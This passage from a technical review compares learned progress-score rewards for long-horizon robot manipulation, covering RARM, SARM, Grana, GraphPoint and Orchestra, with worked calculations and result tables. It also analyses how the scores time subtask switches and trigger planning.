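RoboLongR, by Chen and colleagues, uses the score itself as the reward at every step, so a false jump inflates the reward for as long as the robot stays in the overrated state. If the score is 0.60 instead of 0.37 once the gripper has left the handle, the robot receives an extra 0.23 at every step. With RoboLongR's discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about 15 over 100 steps.

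Even a correct score creates an incentive to linger. An episode ends when the task succeeds, and there is no bonus for success. Suppose the drawer is almost shut and the score is 0.9. Closing it on the next step earns about 1 and ends the episode. Waiting for 100 steps first earns

0.9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 57

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can favour long, high-scoring, unfinished attempts over early completion. Their correction step, which lowers the scores after three high-scoring failures in a row, reduces but does not remove this incentive. It misses a robot that lingers at 0.60, below the 0.65 threshold for correction, and one that lingers at 0.9 but closes the drawer just before the 500-step limit, which counts as a success. RoboLongR's policies still succeeded more often than ReWiND's, so the incentive did not prevent learning.

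### Withholding reward when the match is uncertain

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, pay a reward only when the estimator is confident that the robot has got further than before. RARM needs one successful demonstration of the task. It cuts this reference into short overlapping clips and labels each with its position in the recording, from 0 to 1. While the robot practises, a network trained on ordinary videos compares the robot's latest five frames with every reference clip and picks the best match. The reward is

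- 1 if the match is confident and its label is higher than any accepted so far in the episode
- 0 otherwise

How strong a match must be to count as confident depends on how well the reference clips match one another.

A jump earns a reward of 1 whatever its size, and it can lower the robot's total reward. Suppose the reference has one clip per second and the robot opening a drawer is falsely matched to a clip eight seconds ahead. The robot earns 1 for the jump but nothing for the next eight clips, because it must pass the falsely matched clip before earning more. Its total reward for the episode is 7 lower than that of a robot that reaches each clip in turn.

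When fingers hide a contact at a subtask boundary, the match may be too weak to pass RARM's confidence test, so the progress estimate stays flat until the view clears. The test replaces some false jumps with plateaus. The robot is not penalized for dropping an object, but it gets no reward for repeating work it had already done.

Yang and colleagues compared the total reward for one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one with the confidence test, but 1.89 times as much without it. This is only one pair of attempts, but policies trained without the test also did worse on the two simulated tasks where they tried it. An overly strict test also hurt performance, because it blocked real progress.

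They then improved a pretrained policy on a real two-armed robot through 90 practice attempts per task, using three rewards. The table shows successes in 30 trials.

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

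RARM did best on all four tasks, with the largest lead on clothes folding, which has three stages. When the robot had to pass an object between its arms, Robometer's continuous reward led to far fewer successes than a plain success signal. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable progress estimates, which fits the result but leaves open whether the estimates went wrong at the transfer or elsewhere.

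Yang and colleagues note that RARM is less reliable when stages repeat. When a robot clears five plates, picking up the first can look like picking up the fourth. If RARM confidently matched the first pickup to the fourth, its progress estimate would be too high, and the robot would receive no reward until its actual progress caught up.

### Advantages for each stage

An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Some methods compute it within each stage, so it depends less on how the scores of adjacent stages line up at the boundary.

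Subtracting one progress score from another gives a noisy result. If each score has an independent error of 0.03, the difference has an error of 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042, which is more than the 0.033 of real progress in one second of the drawer task. *χ₀* (2026) addresses this problem with Stage Advantage, a method that trains a network to predict the advantage directly from two observations and the current stage. The prediction can be reduced to a label that marks an action as good or bad. Given the correct stage, the network can correctly judge a withdrawal from the handle on both sides of the boundary.

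*Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) uses no progress difference at all. The advantage of an action chunk is

A = y − V

where y is 1 if the robot completed the stage that the chunk belongs to and 0 if it didn't, and V is the model's current estimate of y. Suppose the robot opens the drawer but then drops the block and fails. If V was 0.6 during opening and 0.5 during placing, the opening actions get +0.4 and the placing actions −0.5. The policy can learn from the good part of a failed attempt, and a jump in a progress curve has no effect because the formula doesn't use one.

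A misplaced boundary can still mislabel part of a stage. If opening succeeded and placing failed, but the labels start placing two seconds too early, the last two seconds of opening get y = 0 and a negative advantage. The error is limited to those two seconds, and it has no effect if both stages succeeded or both failed.

The method is also coarse within a stage. Every action in a completed stage gets y = 1, so even a fumble can't get a negative advantage. A recovery gets a large positive advantage, because V is low when the robot is struggling.

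### Policy results

To test reward-aligned behaviour cloning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy on 200 hours of T-shirt folding, with the data weighted by SARM, weighted by ReWiND, or unweighted. They trained a fourth policy, also without weighting, on the 20 hours of recordings that were under two minutes long. The robot started from a flat or a crumpled shirt, with 12 trials in each condition.

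| Training data and weights | Flat, 20,000 steps | Crumpled, 20,000 steps | Flat, 40,000 steps | Crumpled, 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all, unweighted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| under two minutes, unweighted | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| all, ReWiND weights | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| all, SARM weights | 7 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Weighting clearly helps on these data. After 40,000 steps, the policy trained with SARM's weights succeeded 10 times on flat shirts and 8 times on crumpled ones, compared with 1 and 0 without weights. The advantage over ReWiND is less certain. If the two policies were equally good, gaps at least this large would appear about 19% of the time for flat shirts and 10% for crumpled ones. With the two conditions combined, SARM has 18 successes and ReWiND has 9, in 24 trials each. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time, but this calculation doesn't account for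 variation between training runs.

On flat shirts, keeping only the short recordings worked about as well as ReWiND's weights. Some of the benefit of weighting may therefore come from favouring fast operators, which doesn't require accurate scores at subtask boundaries.

Cao and colleagues tested Grana's weights on the two long assembly tasks. In the first round, every policy started from a base policy that had been trained on 20 demonstrations and succeeded 25% of the time. Each then learned from those demonstrations plus 12 recordings collected with the base policy. In the second round, training started from the best first-round policy and used the original demonstrations plus 12 of that policy's successful attempts. Each result comes from 12 trials.

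| Round and task | Unweighted | SARM2 weights | Grana weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, airplane | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| first, car | 42% | 42% | 58% |
| second, airplane | 50% | – | 75% |
| second, car | 42% | – | 67% |

Grana's weights beat no weights in all four comparisons, but by only two or three trials each, so no single comparison is convincing. SARM2's weights did no better than no weights, which suggests that a less accurate estimator can lose the benefit of weighting entirely. In the second round, all the added attempts had succeeded, so success labels could not be used to separate their good actions from their bad ones. Any benefit from weighting those attempts must come from changes in the score within each attempt.

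Cao and colleagues also used Grana for reinforcement learning on recorded attempts at two shorter tasks. The policies trained with Grana inserted a star in 65% of 20 trials, compared with 50% for the best competing reward, and moved a tube from a box to a rack in 67% of 12 trials, compared with 42%. The star task has only one subtask, so better scores at subtask boundaries can't explain the improvement there.

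For SARM2, Chen and colleagues developed SPIRAL, which learns small corrections to a pretrained policy's actions over several rounds of practice. It combines SARM2's rewards at each step with a reward for final success. The success reward is discounted, so quick successes count more than slow ones, which discourages lingering. The table shows successes after three rounds.

| Reward during practice | Shorts, flat (of 12) | Shorts, crumpled (of 12) | Whiteboard cleaning (of 20) |
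|---|---|---|---|
| before practice | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| success signal only | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| SARM2 | 12 | 8 | 18 |

Success rates rose from 58% to 100% on flat shorts, from 50% to 90% on the whiteboard, and from 33% to 67% on crumpled shorts. All the policies started from one already trained on demonstrations with SARM2's rewards. Plain imitation had succeeded in 1, 0 and 4 trials on the three tests.

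SARM2 led to more successes than Robometer on every test, by two, three and five trials. Both models were fine-tuned on the same labeled robot attempts, so the comparison is fairer than one with the released Robometer. But each policy collected its own attempts in later rounds, so an early difference, whether from the reward or from luck, could grow.

Chen and colleagues show examples in which Robometer's score rises while the robot struggles and stays flat while it makes progress. They argue that such errors can reverse the direction of a policy update, so the robot learns to repeat a mistake. They also attribute the weaker result on crumpled shorts partly to SARM2's own flat or noisy scores. That plateau occurs during flattening, when the model can't detect whether the cloth is getting flatter, rather than at a subtask boundary. The demonstrations for this task were also few and of uneven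 quality.

Across these experiments, more accurate estimators generally accompany better policies. None of the comparisons isolates errors at subtask boundaries, because the estimators also differ within subtasks, in their training data and in how they respond to failure. The RARM comparison with and without the confidence check comes closer because only the check changes, but the check removes uncertain matches anywhere in the task. One could test the effect of boundary errors directly by adding a jump or plateau of known size to an accurate estimator's scores at the annotated boundaries, then training policies on the original and altered scores.

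## Using the score to decide when to switch subtasks

A policy that has learned only single subtasks needs a signal that the current one is over. In several recent systems, a planner turns the instruction into an ordered list of subtasks, the policy works on one at a time, and a score that estimates progress within the current subtask determines when the next one begins. Errors in the score near a boundary therefore change what the robot does. If the subtask is to open a drawer, for example, a score that rises too early makes the robot let go of the handle while the drawer is still half shut, and a score that lags makes it keep pulling after the drawer is open. If the score levels off just below the switching threshold, the robot stays on the same subtask until its time runs out.

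Switching too early is hard to undo because most of these systems only move forward through the list of subtasks. Once they mark the drawer as open, they don't go back to opening it.

### Three switching rules

*GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, 2026) estimates local progress from the positions of the object and its target. It ends a subtask when the score exceeds 0.9 on two consecutive calls to the policy. The robot then opens its gripper, lifts it and starts the next subtask with an empty history, so switching too early makes it drop whatever it is holding.

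Orchestra, the system in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), divides local progress into 11 equal bins. An evaluator assigns a probability to each bin while the policy proposes its next movements. If the last bin is the most probable, Orchestra discards the proposed movements and advances to the next subtask. Otherwise the robot executes 30 actions before the next check.

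The last bin begins at 10/11, or 0.91, so both rules are meant to switch at almost the same point. They can differ when the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the evaluator gives 40% to the last bin and 30% each to the bins two and three places below it. Orchestra switches because the last bin has the highest probability, even though the evaluator gives a 60% probability that the robot hasn't reached it. If the bins stand for values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the average is 0.85, which would not pass a threshold of 0.9.

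In *Reasoning on Call*, Cen and colleagues add a separate output that predicts whether a switch is due. It uses the same internal features as the progress score, which detects trouble, but has its own labels. This output requests a switch by calling the slower reasoning model, which checks whether the subtask is complete before any switch. The extra training frames from around the boundaries help the output learn when to make these requests.

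### Where the "complete" label begins

Wen and colleagues generate their labels from elapsed time within each subtask. Frame n of a segment with T frames has a progress of n/T, and it belongs to the last bin if

n/T > 10/11

In their example, T is 110, so frames 101 to 110 all carry the "complete" label. An evaluator that reproduced these labels perfectly could therefore trigger a switch at frame 101, nine frames before the annotated end, or 0.45 seconds early at their real robot's rate of 20 frames per second. The period labeled "complete" is longer in longer subtasks. In a 30-second subtask, it would cover the last 2.7 seconds, when the robot might still be lowering an object into place.

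Whether the switch comes early also depends on when Orchestra checks, which is at the start of a subtask and after every 30 actions. A robot moving at the demonstrated pace would be at frames 1, 31, 61 and 91 at the first four checks. Frame 91 has a progress of 0.83, which is in the second-to-last bin, so even a perfect evaluator would wait until the next check, at what would be frame 121, and switch 11 frames late in this example. With a ten-frame window and checks 30 frames apart, roughly one in three subtasks of about this length would switch inside the window and the others after the end.

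The late check also requires the evaluator to recognize a finished subtask from frames later than any it was trained on under that instruction, because its training segments stop at frame 110. This is easy if the robot holds still, but harder if it starts to move away.

### Threshold, delay and false switches

A lower threshold makes a system switch earlier, and requiring several calls to agree makes it switch later. If local progress rises evenly over a subtask of T seconds, the threshold is θ, and m calls spaced δ seconds apart must agree, the switch comes ahead of the end by

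(1 − θ)T − (m − 1)δ

The switch can come up to δ later than this because the score may cross the threshold between calls. GraphPoint's full pipeline makes about 2.1 calls per second, so δ is roughly half a second. With its threshold of 0.9 and two calls, a 30-second subtask would end 2.5 seconds too early, a 10-second one 0.5 seconds too early, and a 3-second one 0.2 seconds too late, so no single threshold suits all three.

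Raising the threshold to 0.98 would nearly remove the error on the 30-second subtask, but the robot would never switch if the score levelled off at 0.95.

The second call protects against brief errors. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of a false score above 0.9, and a ten-second subtask includes 20 calls. If one call were enough, the chance of a false switch would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

With two calls in a row, the chance that both are wrong is below 1% if their errors are independent. But if the gripper hides the block for a full second, both calls can be wrong for the same reason, and the second adds only delay.

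Luo and Wang do not report results for other thresholds or for a single call, so this trade-off has only been calculated for GraphPoint. Wen and colleagues measured how the evaluator's inputs affect switch timing by comparing three learned signals with the simulator's completion signal, using 500 cases for each.

| Signal | Early | On time | False switch on timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| classifier: done or not done | 1.2% | 55.4% | 43.4% |
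| 11 bins, current image | 12.8% | 77.0% | 10.2% |
| 11 bins, six images | 2.6% | 96.6% | 0.8% |

The last column presumably counts cases in which the robot used up its allowed actions before the signal came. Adding five earlier images reduced both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold could not do. A short sequence of images shows whether a block is resting on the table or still moving, which a single image may not show.

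The classifier was trained to detect the same moment, since it counted a frame as done only if it belonged to the last of the 11 bins, but it often failed to signal completion. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no classifier typically outputs "done" only when its probability is above 50%, while the last of 11 bins can be the most likely one at 40%. Done frames also make up only one eleventh of the training data, which biases the classifier toward "not done".

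### Scores that restart with every subtask

A local progress score should drop when the robot moves on to a new subtask. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, show this in traces from a real robot. Their predictor receives the current instruction and an image from the front camera, and a recurrent memory carries information from one image to the next. When the score reaches the threshold, the system clears this memory and supplies the next instruction. The score then falls and climbs again, so the curve for a five-step task is a sawtooth with one tooth per subtask.

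The score is meant to drop when a new subtask begins, whereas a drop on a whole-task curve would mean lost work. Adding credit for completed subtasks, as Grana does, would turn the sawtooth into a single rising curve. A monitor that looks for falling scores must not flag the restart as a failure, so Cen and colleagues look for declines only within a single subtask.

The rise within each tooth is not meant to be even either. Zhang and colleagues train the predictor on an S-shaped target with its centre at 0.5 and a slope setting of 0.1. If they rescale the tanh function to the range from 0 to 1 in the usual way, the target is

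½ × [1 + tanh((x − 0.5) / 0.1)]

where x is the share of the subtask's frames that have passed. The target is 0.02 at x = 0.3 and 0.98 at x = 0.7, so it is almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A predictor that matched it would pass 0.9 when only 61% of the time had elapsed, almost four seconds before the end of a ten-second subtask. In the published traces the score crosses the threshold near the end of a stage. Either the trained predictor climbs later than its target, or the threshold is very close to 1. In both cases, the target itself barely distinguishes a subtask that is nearly finished from one that is finished.

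The policy plans its actions in chunks, and the system changes the instruction only between chunks. If the score crosses the threshold early in a chunk, the robot completes the rest of the chunk under the old instruction. The system then switches even if the score has fallen back below the threshold, so a single false reading is enough to cause a switch. GraphPoint's rule would not switch on such a reading.

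### Learned switching and supplied completion signals

To measure how much errors in the learned signal reduced performance, all three teams replaced that signal with a correct completion signal and kept the policy and subtask order the same.

| Test | Measure | Learned signal | Supplied signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Wang, simulation | first two subtasks completed | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Luo and Wang, simulation | all three subtasks completed | 38.3% | 50.8% |
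| Wen and colleagues, simulation | consecutive subtasks completed | 7.350 | 7.374 |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulation, best policy | both subtasks completed in order | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, real robot | average progress score | 0.67 | 0.75 |

GraphPoint's results come from six three-step sequences with 20 trials each. The robot completed all three subtasks in 46 of 120 trials with the learned signal and in 61 with the simulator's. If the two signals were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 5% to 7% of the time. The loss occurs after the second subtask. Of the trials that completed it, 44% also completed the third with the learned signal, compared with 62% with the simulator's. The second switch may have left the gripper or an object in a bad position, or the system may have ended the third subtask too soon, but Luo and Wang do not distinguish between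 these possibilities.

On the hardest sequence, however, the robot completed the first two subtasks in 8 of 20 trials with the learned signal, compared with 2 of 20 with the simulator's. A simulator reports success as soon as its goal condition holds, which could be while the object is still in the gripper or moving. Releasing the object at that instant might spoil the result, and the learned rule's extra call would then help. If so, the simulator's signal does not always mark the best moment to switch, and the 12.5-point difference on full sequences does not measure boundary errors alone.

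For Orchestra, the difference was negligible. The two signals differed by at most 0.15 subtasks in each of the five environments, on sequences of 6 to 18 subtasks. If 3.4% of switches are mistimed, as in the test with 500 cases, about a fifth of all runs of seven subtasks should contain at least one mistimed switch. Most of these errors must therefore have been harmless, unless the 500 test cases were harder than usual. On the real robot, Wen and colleagues attribute 6.1% of 65 recorded failures to progress estimation and 87.7% to the robot's movements. In one of the progress failures, the robot had put the bread in place, but the evaluator did not recognize this in time.

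Zhang and colleagues tested 13 tasks on a real robot, with five attempts each. Their progress score gives credit for starting and completing each subtask. The supplied signal scored higher than the learned estimate on nine tasks, lower on three and the same on one. The two largest gaps were on tasks that begin with pressing a start button, where the supplied signal averaged 0.80 against 0.48 and 0.94 against 0.72. A button may look the same before and after a press, which would make this boundary unusually hard to detect from the front camera. Five attempts per task are too few to rule out chance.

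Even with a correct signal for when to switch, the best policy in Zhang and colleagues' simulation completed only 19.7% of two-task sequences. It succeeded in almost nine out of ten attempts at single tasks, averaged over 50 tasks, and two independent tasks at that rate would both succeed more than three quarters of the time. The researchers trace the problem to each subtask's starting state. The policy learned every subtask from a standard starting position, but in a sequence the arm and the objects are wherever the previous subtask left them.

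Training another policy on more varied starting states raised its success rate from 2.6% to 18.2%, with correct timing supplied in both cases. Returning only the arm to its standard position between subtasks gave 9.5%. A badly timed switch can add to the difficulty by starting the next subtask from an even less familiar state.

### Having a reasoning model review each switch

Cen and colleagues reduce the harm from a false signal by having the reasoning model confirm every switch. The model can reject the request and keep the robot on the current subtask, or accept that the subtask is complete but choose a different successor. A false request mainly wastes time. The monitor runs at 7.1 queries per second when it only estimates progress, but at 0.53 when it also writes out the next subtask. That slower query takes almost two seconds, not counting the reasoning model's review.

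They tested four versions of the system on nine simulated tasks:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| policy with the full instruction | 5.9% |
| with image history added | 14.7% |
| with the monitor choosing subtasks | 63.7% |
| with the reasoning model added | 98.1% |

In one failure without the reasoning model, the system moved to the next subtask although the object was facing the wrong way, and the final position did not match the goal. The reasoning model prevented this, but it also corrected grasps and sometimes took control of the arm, so better switching accounts for only part of the last 34-point gain.

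The ablation does not show whether a separate switch output works better than a threshold on the progress score, because no version used the score alone. The weak result for the done-or-not-done classifier in Wen and colleagues is a reason for caution, but Cen and colleagues train their switch output differently, jointly with a progress score and with extra frames from around the boundaries.

### Using the score to call for planning

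In an experiment on tractor assembly, Cao and colleagues use Grana to decide when a robot needs help. While the policy runs, Grana estimates the current subtask and the whole-task progress at regular intervals. The system smooths the subtask index by waiting for several estimates in a row to agree, so a single wrong one can't cause an alarm. Planning starts under either of two conditions:

- the whole-task score has risen by less than δ over the last W seconds
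- the smoothed index has moved forward by more than one subtask at once

The first condition detects a stall, including a score that falls after the robot drops a part. The second detects a skipped subtask, for example when the robot reaches for the drill before it has mounted a wheel. It uses a sudden forward jump in the estimate, which is otherwise a problem, as the signal.

Smoothing can cause false alarms of its own. If Grana made one estimate per second and three had to agree, a subtask lasting less than two seconds could never register. The smoothed index would skip from the previous subtask to the next one, and the system would report a missed step even though the robot had done everything correctly.

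The stall test depends on the length of the subtasks. With ten equal shares, a subtask that takes 60 seconds raises the score by only 0.017 in ten seconds. If W were ten seconds and δ were 0.02, normal work on that subtask would count as a stall. A false jump has the opposite effect. If the score rises by a whole subtask while the robot is stuck, the test misses the stall until the jump is more than W seconds old. Cao and colleagues do not publish the settings they used.

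Once planning starts, the robot pauses while a world-action model, a policy that also predicts video of the results of its actions, generates four candidate action chunks. Each includes a 1.6-second predicted video. Grana scores the last frame of each video, and the robot executes the candidate with the highest progress. If predicted progress falls in all four, the system rejects them and generates new ones. Planning ends when the robot is clearly into the next subtask, has almost finished the last one, or reaches a time limit.

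The task was to mount four wheels on a toy tractor, fasten them with a drill, flip the body and set the tractor upright. The policy completed 2 of 10 assemblies alone and 9 of 10 with Grana and planning, using the same ten starting layouts. A difference this large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. Without planning, the robot dropped or tilted wheels and skipped steps. In the one failure with planning, it mounted all four wheels but did not set the tractor upright.

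The experiment tests monitoring and planning together. Grana both decided when to plan and chose among the imagined futures, so its choice of actions could have produced most of the gain even if the alarms were poorly timed. Comparing Grana with a system that planned continuously, or with one that started planning at random moments for the same total time, would show how much the alarms contribute.
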